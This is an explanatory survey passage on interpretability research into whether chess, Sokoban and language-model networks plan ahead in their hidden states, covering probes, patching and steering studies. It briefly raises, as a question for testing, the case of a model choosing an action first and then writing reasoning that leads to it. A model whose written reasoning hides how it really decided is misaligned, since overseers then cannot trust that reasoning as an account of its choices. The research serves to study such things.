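Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested what Leela would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. They passed the hidden states after each layer directly to the part of the network that picks a move, a technique called the logit lens. This gave them a player for every layer, and in a tournament the players got better with depth. The rating was 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after the second-to-last layer, and 2268 for the full network.

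In some puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the full network chose another. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They kept only puzzles in which the network gave each of the player's later correct moves a probability above 50% once the earlier ones had been made on the board, so it seemed able to find the continuation. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

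The researchers repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles to check whether the lookahead had failed. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Cutting the single link in head 12 of layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Leela also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move Leela chose.

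The network did look ahead, but lookahead may not explain every early success. Middle layers tend to favour captures and checks. More than three quarters of the forgotten solutions are captures, and a similar share are checks, so a middle layer could pick the right move simply because it is a capture or a check. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on puzzles where patching had revealed lookahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. After they cut the one link, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, it stayed first because of other lookahead pathways, simpler preferences, or both.

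The final layers add a preference for safety. In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers used an older chess program's scores for things like king safety and threats, and found that Leela's early and middle layers favour attack, while its late layers give more and more weight to defence. When they shifted the hidden states after layer 13 to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before the change and failed 129 that it had solved.

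This is good evidence that the preference for safety causes many of the failures. However, the shift did more than uncover answers the network had already found, because it also let the network solve about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Most sacrifices lose in ordinary games, so the preference for safety is a kind of knowledge about the future, averaged over many games. The final layers made the network much stronger overall and did harm only in positions where that average is misleading.

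Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training examples on the forgotten puzzles. Its top choice was the correct move in 99.4% of them, so the training target did not cause the errors either. A network can compute a good continuation and still make a choice that looks short-sighted. In these positions, an observer who saw only Leela's moves would underestimate its lookahead.

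### Reading a plan off a Sokoban network

Leela uses only one forward pass per move. To study the effect of extra time, researchers have used a different kind of network on the puzzle game Sokoban. The player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, built a network that runs three layers three times before each move, feeding the top layer's output back into the bottom one. It also keeps its memory from one move to the next. They trained it by reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes, without giving it the rules of the game or a search program. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of ordinary test levels and beat several networks whose designs imitate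 planning algorithms.

Success alone doesn't show that the network plans, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in its memory. The memory is laid out like the grid, with a small set of numbers for each square. For every square, they trained one probe to predict whether the player would step there again and from which side, and another to predict whether the next box on it would leave and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the level itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the grid, most of them formed routes from boxes to targets.

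The probes might have picked up information that plays no part in any plan, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing that information changed the network's route. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short route. At squares along the short route, they added to the network's memory the pattern that their probe associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for going that way. They counted a change as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with patterns from untrained probes.

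| Layer they edited | Player's route: probe patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the player's route nearly always worked, and those to the box's route usually did. There were 200 levels for each type of edit, made by rotating and reflecting 25 simple designs. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on ordinary levels with a separately trained copy of the network. They could read the plan without a probe, because particular numbers in the network's memory each stand for a move in one direction. Editing the numbers for box moves made the network take a different action in 86% of the cases they tried.

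Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of the planning method from the network's weights. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target. Each time its layers run, it extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so another route can replace it. If a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other, and soon only the one with the slightly stronger signal stays active. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active.

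So this network does search, in the sense that it compares several possible futures, but the comparison is crude. In training, the network received a small penalty for every step, yet the strength of a route in its memory doesn't reflect the route's length. The network usually chooses short routes only because they connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

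### Extra steps before the first move

Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra computing time by forcing the trained network to stand still at the start of a level while its layers kept processing the same grid. With up to ten extra steps, it solved about 5 percentage points more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) reproduced this in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Success on medium levels rose from 76.6% with no extra steps to 81.3% with six, and more than six did not help. On levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network put its first three boxes on their targets later than it had without them, and the fourth sooner. In one level, without the extra steps, it started by pushing a convenient box one square to the right, which made it impossible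 to place another. After six steps of standing still, it started with a different box and solved the level.

The network's training rewarded patience. It earned 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a discount factor of 0.97. An ordinary level typically takes about 30 steps to solve, so the 10 points are still worth about 4 at the start. The early push was therefore a mistake, like that of an agent that values B but chooses A because it looks only one step ahead, and more computation corrected it.

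The plans also improved when Bush and colleagues gave their network five extra steps, or 15 runs of its layers. Over those steps, the plan they read from its memory predicted its actions steadily better. They also found that, among versions of the network saved during training, those with clearer plans in memory gained more from extra time.

The network had also learned to give itself more time to plan. In some levels it walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that most of these loops begin within the first five steps of a level, and that the network's plans are worse than usual when a loop begins and improve faster than usual during it. Six forced steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the network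 then made exactly the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels, which suggests that the loops are useful mainly for the time they provide.

Extra time did not always help. With six extra steps, the network solved 6.9% of medium levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. An adapted version of the network could handle long zigzag corridors on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, but it failed on larger ones no matter how much extra time it had.

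The value of more computation also varies from task to task. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) trained networks that decide before every action whether to process their hidden state again, up to eight times. On twelve tasks, mostly robot control and navigation, these networks averaged 3.3 rounds. They did better than the best fixed-round network on seven tasks and worse on four. On two of those four, the best fixed-round network used only one round.

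### From one game to language models

Neural networks can look ahead without writing anything down, as Leela and the Sokoban network do. Leela does it in a single pass through 15 layers. Its training was myopic but still produced far-sighted computation, because the training examples came from a search that looked ahead. Similarly, some of the text that language models learn from was written by people who had planned ahead, but a model may still find a shortcut, as in the star-graph task.

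These results don't show how often language models look ahead. Each of these networks was trained on only one game, with fixed rules, a fully visible board and a clear measure of success. Their hidden states also have a place for every square, which helps. A language model agent often can't see its whole environment, has no such map of it, and must use the same weights for many other tasks. Even for chess there is no figure for how often lookahead matters, because Jenner and colleagues kept only one puzzle in forty, choosing those where they most expected to find it. Bush and colleagues found signs of plans in a Sokoban network without recurrent memory and in a network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

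The Sokoban experiments are the closest wordless counterpart to written reasoning, since in both cases a network does more computation before it acts. The Sokoban network feeds the full output of its top layer back to the bottom after each round, so it can strengthen or erase a route without stating it. A language model has to write a conclusion down to feed it back to the bottom layer, which may commit the model to that conclusion. With extra computation but without that risk, the Sokoban network became less greedy on balance. If longer written reasoning made a language model more greedy, the first causes to check would be the text and the training that shaped it, rather than the extra computation.

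## Planning inside language models before the words appear

Attention modules in a language model's later forward passes use hidden states from earlier ones. Each hidden state therefore helps the model predict both the next token and tokens further on. Leela works out a future chess move because doing so helps it choose the present one. A language model might also compute something irrelevant to the next token solely because it will be useful in a later pass.

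### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) defined this possibility precisely and tested it. They call it *pre-caching* when a model computes and stores something now that only later tokens need. They call the alternative *breadcrumbs*, when the computation that helps most with the present token also happens to help with later ones. An example of breadcrumbs is a model registering that the subject is plural after "The dogs", which helps with both the next word and a verb ten words later. If the model also picked the sentence's last word at that point, and that choice made no difference to the next word, it would be pre-caching.

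Probing can't show whether a model computes information specifically for later tokens or leaves breadcrumbs, meaning information computed to predict the next token that also helps with later ones. Either way, the hidden state contains information about later tokens. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed the training. Training normally adjusts all the computation that contributed to an error at one token, including computation at earlier tokens. Their *myopic training* blocks the adjustments to earlier forward passes, so each pass learns only to predict its own next token, though it can still use information from earlier passes. The *myopia gap* is how much worse the best myopic model predicts than the best ordinary model. If the gap is small, a model can predict almost as well with breadcrumbs alone.

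Ordinary next-token training is also myopic in that it doesn't reward the model for choosing a word that makes the rest easier to write. But it does train the model's hidden states to help with later predictions, and Wu and colleagues removed this part of the training signal.

They first built a task that a small network can hardly solve without pre-caching. The model reads 64 random numbers, one at a time. At each position, with probability *p*, it must output

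sin(10*x*₁) + sin(10*x*₂) + … + sin(10*x*₁₀),

where *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the ten previous numbers. Otherwise it just repeats the current number. A two-layer transformer can manage this if its first layer works out each sine as the number arrives, when no output needs it yet, and its second layer adds up ten stored sines. If it stores nothing, the second layer has to compute all ten at once.

Ordinary models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. Probes also found the sine in the first layer's output in ordinary models, even at *p* = 0.01, when about nine in ten sines are never useful. So next-token training can teach a transformer to prepare for the future, even when the preparation rarely helps.

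### How much ordinary text demands

Wu and colleagues got a different result with natural language. They trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on 64-token passages. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the last column converts it back into a typical probability.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
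|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| No access to earlier hidden states | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier hidden states, so breadcrumbs can account for most of that benefit in GPT-2. The researchers also trained a model to predict only the next token while it read earlier hidden states from the finished ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that GPT-2 gives up very little accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones.

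The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Here the researchers started from published models that had already had ordinary training, so the larger gap may partly reflect how well each size adapts to losing something it had learned, and not only how much pre-caching helps it.

Model size isn't the only influence, though. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a loss of 3.29 with myopic training against 2.53 without, a gap six times GPT-2's. The stories may depend more on pre-caching than GPT-2's web passages did, but some of the larger gap may come from a difference in method. Wu and colleagues still let later errors train the weights that extract information from earlier hidden states, while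 Rofin and colleagues blocked that training too.

Rofin and colleagues then looked for pre-caching in Gemma 2 2B, a trained Google model with 2 billion parameters. They removed individual features (directions in the hidden state that often correspond to a recognisable concept) and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on all later tokens. They also trained a simple readout to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. Features that mattered mostly for later tokens contributed less to this readout than features that mattered for the next one. The researchers call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about future tokens that a readout can predict, but this kind of readout could easily miss a stored value that is only an ingredient of a later output, such as the sine in the synthetic task.

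Predicting the next token may interfere with storing information for later ones when the same hidden state has to do both. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, gave the model an extra step after each token to make the prediction, which left the token's own hidden states free to store information. The loss fell at all five model sizes they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Most of the increase in this improvement came from the extra computation. Compared with a model that had the same extra step without the separation, the improvement was about 0.02 at every size. So the two jobs do interfere with each other, but only mildly and by roughly the same amount at these sizes.

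### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the studies of rhyme, planning means settling on a later word and choosing the words before it to fit. Pre-caching doesn't require a goal like this, since a model can store a sine without deciding on anything.

A model writing the second line of a couplet could start with anything plausible and find a rhyme at the end, or choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Their company, Anthropic, released this lightweight model in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

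The researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's MLP modules with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, they found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the rabbit features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, describing the hunger as "a powerful habit". The word "like", three words before the original rhyme, had depended on the plan, because the rabbit features promoted it by activating other features that set up a comparison.

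In another test, they suppressed both rhymes and injected a feature for "green" from a different poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. Across 25 random poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" there made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem about a moonlit night, the model rewrote the line to end with a meadow's "verdant green", although "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

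This is direct evidence that a language model can choose a word about a line ahead and write towards it, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their tools missed the features. They also describe their examples as cases where their method worked, and it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts.

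### The same couplet in a smaller model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the Claude result into a general test. To count as planning for a later token, a feature must push the output towards that token. Subtracting the feature early must also change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. They leave a case undecided if the later token already appears in the prompt or if the subtraction makes the output nonsense.

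When given the carrot line, a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the test. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word, where they combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". The model had improvised a successful rhyme, so a good rhyme is not in itself a sign of planning.

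The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 short Python problems that it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached no verdict on the other 36. One problem was to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as element 1. A feature for "1" was active eight tokens early, before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket without a rule, and the program failed its test. But a feature for "1" is less specific than one for "rabbit". Suppressing it might have removed information about which element the problem referred to, which the model would need however it solved the problem.

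These plans can also be wrong. The base model, which had no instruction training, solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, the researchers found features for the token in the correct formula and features for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. The model followed the wrong plan, but it produced the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features.

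### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Grammar offers a shorter and cleaner test of planning than verse. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used sentences like this to test five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They say a model is planning if its internal representation of a word causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", but this isn't planning under their definition because the representation doesn't cause the model to write "is".

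Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it should have, doing so in more than 80% of cases. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The researchers found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed made it much more likely. Boosting the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have the same mechanism in a weaker form.

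Hanna and Ameisen also test for planning with arithmetic, which addresses the objection that "an accountant" is effectively a single unit for the model and so needs no planning. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to work out the number before it can choose correctly between "is" and "are". The larger models do this, but some smaller ones get the number right and still write "there are 1 dog".

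Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found a similar effect in all 23 models they tested, which came from four families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", then altered the hidden state at the question mark to favour the other noun. The article tended to change to match. This is consistent with the finding that only the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chooses the article well. A small model's article may change when researchers strongly favour a noun, even if the noun normally has too little influence to overcome the model's usual preference for "a".

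### Couplets across many models

Maar and colleagues also tested the 23 models on couplets. They averaged the hidden states from 85 first lines ending in one rhyme, such as "-ick", and separately from 85 ending in another, such as "-ain". They multiplied the difference between the two averages, called a *steering vector*, by 1.5 and added it to the hidden state at a single token while the model wrote the second line. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended in the original one.

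To check whether the words before the rhyme had changed to suit it, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. For example, after a line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model, shown only "And stood for years, enduring every", supplies an "-ick" word more often than chance, the earlier words must have led up to the rhyme. All 23 models supplied the right rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to their new rhymes about as well as normal lines led to theirs.

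Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen3's couplets. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for one rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. With this steering, the largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The intermediate words changed too, but the changes didn't help the model reach the new rhyme. While the steering was on, the model was as likely to reach it from its original words as from the changed ones.

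Tracing the features showed that when Qwen3 writes a couplet, the ending usually has little influence on how the second line begins. Partway through the line, features that signal its approaching end become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line, which supplies the sound to match. In a small minority of couplets, the researchers also found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night".

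### Where the rhyme has its effect

The line break is the same token whatever the rhyme, so any information about the rhyme there must come from the model's own processing. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They distinguish a *planning-compatible representation*, where a probe can read the coming rhyme much better at one token than at others, from a *causally active planning site*, where replacing the hidden state redirects the rhyme.

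In the largest model of each family, a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break, on average about eight tokens before it appeared. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The signal at the line break was stronger in larger models.

They then used five pairs of prompts, whose first lines ended in words like "fright" and "fear", and patched hidden states from one run into the other. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the hidden states at every layer for one token.

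| Model | Patched at the last word of line one | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word. Around layer 30, the influence moved to the line break, and patching a single layer there redirected up to 63% of lines (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. These tests used only five pairs of prompts, but steering vectors built from far more data gave the same result for the largest model in each family.

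The other 13 models didn't rely on the line break, even where a probe could read the rhyme there.

### Why the verdicts differ

The studies agree more about where models plan than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues got their result for all 23 models by steering at the last word. When they steered at the line break, they saw a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, the second of which Ma and Rui didn't test. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude also uses the line break.

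The disagreement is about what counts as planning. A model could write the second line of a poem with no regard for rhyme, then look back at the first line when it needs the final word. It would pass some of these tests without planning at all.

| Test | Would the look-back model pass? | Real models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the hidden state at the last word of line one changes the rhyme (Maar and colleagues; Ma and Rui) | Yes | Nearly all |
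| Changing the hidden state at the line break changes the rhyme (Ma and Rui) | Only if it looks there for the sound | Gemma-3-27B |
| Line two leads to the rhyme even without line one (Maar and colleagues) | No | All 23, compared with chance |
| Words written under steering suit the new rhyme better than the old words do (Hanna and Ameisen) | No | None clearly, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Removing the planned word changes the words before it (Lindsey and colleagues; Nainani and colleagues) | No | Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not Gemma 2 2B |

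Interventions at the last word of the first line are the weakest evidence of planning. Some of Ma and Rui's successful patches were in the first two or three layers, where the hidden state probably encodes little more than the word itself. Changing it there is almost the same as editing the prompt, so any model that can rhyme should respond. Even their test at the line break measured only the final rhyme. Their prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, and they didn't measure whether the remaining words changed to suit the new ending.

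Maar and colleagues' test that omits the first line is harder to pass by looking back, and the Qwen3 models passed it. Yet Hanna and Ameisen found almost no backward planning in the same family. A model can beat chance on Maar and colleagues' test with only a slight tendency to prepare for the rhyme, and a few words of preparation are enough: "the day and the" leads to "night" without any plan for the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new words helped while the model was still being steered towards the new rhyme. If the steering determines the last word by itself, better preparation will make little measurable difference, and the test may miss planning that exists.

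The studies also used different criteria for planning. Nainani and colleagues required a feature for a particular word, so a model that represented only the rhyme sound in advance would fail their test. Qwen3 represents the vowel and consonant of some rhymes separately, which limits the possible endings without determining one, whereas Claude's features represented whole words.

Finally, a method may fail to detect planning that is there. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, couldn't redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B with any of six standard methods, including patching and steering vectors, although Maar and colleagues' steering worked in models half that size. Injecting features like those used on Claude did work, and in one prompt it raised the probability of "around" from almost nothing to 46%. But it worked only at the last token of a prompt that already contained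 most of the final line, where the model is choosing the next word and not planning ahead. Jacopin found no effect at the line break.

The evidence that models plan a whole line is therefore good for Claude 3.5 Haiku, suggestive for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and weak for the other models. Even in Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that bring in the rhyme mostly affect the output towards the end of the line. Larger models commonly seem to plan two or three tokens ahead, as with "an accountant", and small ones seem to do so weakly.

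### From tokens to actions

The longest well-supported plans in these studies extend about one line ahead, or roughly eight tokens. Hanna and Ameisen found that models of up to 14 billion parameters rarely plan several tokens ahead. The myopia experiments can't support a much longer range, because Wu and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens and didn't measure how far ahead the stored information was useful.

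An agent's command is often about as long as a line of verse, so a model that plans one line ahead might choose which file to open before it writes the word "open", but that is still one action. Planning two actions ahead is different from planning a rhyme because the model has to anticipate what the file will contain or how a program will respond, not just its own text. None of the couplet experiments tests whether models can do this.

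An agent whose model plans only a few tokens ahead can still make far-sighted choices. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", it could weigh a reward two steps later in the task within one forward pass and write "B" as its next token, much as the chess network Leela considers future moves. Methods that search hidden states for upcoming words would not detect this, because the delayed reward need not correspond to any word the model is about to write.

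These results may also understate how much current agents plan. The largest model in the studies has 70 billion parameters, the only commercial one dates from 2024, and the capacity to plan generally grew with size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing, the cause of the star-graph failure, also puts little pressure on language models to plan. But developers also train many agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

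The models in these experiments also did not write out any reasoning before they answered. A model that can choose "rabbit" and then write a line that leads to it might also choose an action and then write reasoning that leads to it. In that case, the written reasoning would not extend the agent's planning horizon. Researchers could test this by reading the hidden states before and during the reasoning to see when the choice appears.

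## Probing how far the hidden plan reaches during written reasoning

When a model begins writing out its reasoning, its hidden states might already contain all the steps and the answer, or they might contain only the next step or two, with the model working out the rest as it writes. To test this, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on hidden states from every stage of a model's reasoning. They concluded that the model plans only a short way ahead in its hidden states.

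### The Tele-Lens probe

The Tele-Lens probe takes the hidden state at one token and one layer. It compresses this vector to 256 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function and expands the result to the original size. The language model's own output matrix then turns the expanded vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Xu and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. The length probe outputs a single number. The answer probe needed a fixed set of options for every task, so they turned the maths problems into multiple-choice questions.

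The experiments used 12 tasks. Three need an explicit step-by-step procedure: parity, "Cycle" (deciding whether one-way links connect two points) and "Subsum" (finding the last digit of the largest sum one can make from a list without using neighbouring numbers). Five involve maths or logic, and four mainly test knowledge and reading.

The two models were Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on the 12 tasks by reinforcement learning. The smaller model wrote about 1,300 characters of reasoning per problem, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B, and followed more regular patterns. Xu and colleagues treat its foresight as an upper bound, but this is debatable because the training rewarded correct answers at the end of written reasoning and did not specifically encourage the model to work them out early.

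### When the answer becomes readable

In this version of parity, both models count in writing how often a digit such as 2 occurs in a string, and the researchers applied the probe after each digit. In the 7B model, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of 0.51 with one digit left to count and 0.97 after the last digit. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 0.51 and 0.94. In Cycle, the probe could detect the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or gone all the way round a loop.

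| Task | Guessing | Qwen3-32B without reasoning | Qwen3-32B with reasoning | When a probe can read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% | After the last digit |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% | After a complete path or loop |
| Subsum | 10% | 8.4% | 94.7% | Near the end |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20% | 49.0% | 97.9% | Mostly near the end |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% | Partly from the start |
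| Common sense (CSQA) | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% | Partly from the start |

On the last two tasks, the probe could often pick out the answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost every task, these early readings were less accurate than the same model's direct answers with reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues infer that the early signal is a rough impression and not the result of a plan. The comparison favors direct answers a little, though, because a model that has to answer at once uses all its layers to produce the answer, while a model starting to reason is preparing to write something like "Okay, let's see".

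The early signal was still useful. When the probe was confident within the first five tokens, the researchers stopped the reasoning and made Qwen3-32B answer directly. This happened on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of the general-knowledge questions and none of the parity problems. Average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

### Coming words and total length

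Xu and colleagues counted a prediction of an upcoming token as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five predictions. In the 7B model, accuracy was generally above 50% only for about the next two tokens. It stayed high further ahead on tasks such as parity, where the reasoning repeats a fixed format. Accuracy was much lower overall in Qwen3-32B.

This target measures foresight about wording, which is only part of planning. Tokens are chosen partly at random, so the exact word eight places ahead is often not settled yet. A model's plan could also fix which case to check next but leave many ways to phrase it. The final answer is a better target because it doesn't depend on phrasing.

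Probes predicted the length of the reasoning poorly on most tasks. They did well on parity and Subsum, but the reasoning in those tasks grows with the input, so a probe can predict its length from the length of the question. In Cycle, the reasoning grows with the distance between the two points, which the model can't determine without tracing the path, and the predictions were unreliable.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a more positive result, mostly for Qwen models. A linear probe on the question alone predicted the number of reasoning tokens, and changing the strength of one direction in the hidden state made the reasoning longer or shorter. This finding and the less positive one could both be right, because a model might set a general level of effort according to how hard a question looks, perhaps by making the token that ends the reasoning less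 likely, without representing any of the steps.

### Three studies that found more foresight

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single hidden state reveals about later tokens in ordinary text. They took a state from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and inserted it into an unrelated prompt optimised to bring out the state's contents. For example, a state taken after "Madison Square Garden is located in" should make the model produce "New York City" from the new prompt. For the token after next, this method matched the original model's prediction about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that guessed each token from the one before it.

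The new run also received the tokens in between, so it already had "New" when it predicted "York". The researchers tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy was 26% when GPT-J was less than 30% confident of its next token and 95% when it was more than 90% confident. The study shows that a hidden state can contain the rest of a familiar phrase. This is consistent with Tele-Lens, which also found some information about the next few tokens.

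In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict six properties of the coming response: its length, its number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would introduce, which multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining itself, whether that kind of answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a statement correctly. The probes beat chance on all six in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including on datasets they weren't trained on.

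A probe might predict most of these properties through shortcuts. A long maths problem tends to need more steps, an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer, and the first line of a story may suggest an animal. Dong and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the prompt's length or text, so it is hard to tell how much the hidden states add. The responses were also short. The explanation before a multiple-choice answer was often a single sentence, and a model may be able to answer such questions without written reasoning.

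They also found that probe accuracy starts high, dips in the middle of a response and rises again near the end, which they interpret as a global plan followed by local writing. The dip may have a simpler explanation in the probes' training data. To get more data, they added examples cut off a few tokens before the animal or answer appeared. The probes therefore trained mainly on states from the beginning and from just before the answer, and may have been worse at reading states in between.

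In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) used a model's hidden state before it had written anything to predict whether its written reasoning would reach the correct answer. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Their baseline was BERT, an older language model that saw only the text of the problem.

| Problems | Llama 3.1 8B: text only | Llama 3.1 8B: hidden state | Mistral 7B: text only | Mistral 7B: hidden state |
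|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The hidden state added between 1.6 and 7.3 percentage points, so cues in the problem's text explain much of the result. The rest may well reflect a better estimate of difficulty rather than a solution. Afzal and colleagues also interrupted Llama halfway through its reasoning on 100 olympiad problems and asked for an answer. This answer matched the eventual one in only 28 cases, even though the probe had done best on these problems. The interruption itself caused some of the mismatch, since only 57 of the 100 answers matched when the reasoning was 99% complete.

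### Answers that are there before the reasoning

Methods that don't train a probe on the answers give better evidence of early answers. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) converted the hidden states of Gemma-3-4B directly into words, using the logit lens and a variant that allows for what later layers usually do. For 258 questions that the model answered correctly with step-by-step reasoning, it checked whether the answer was the top word at any point before the reasoning began.

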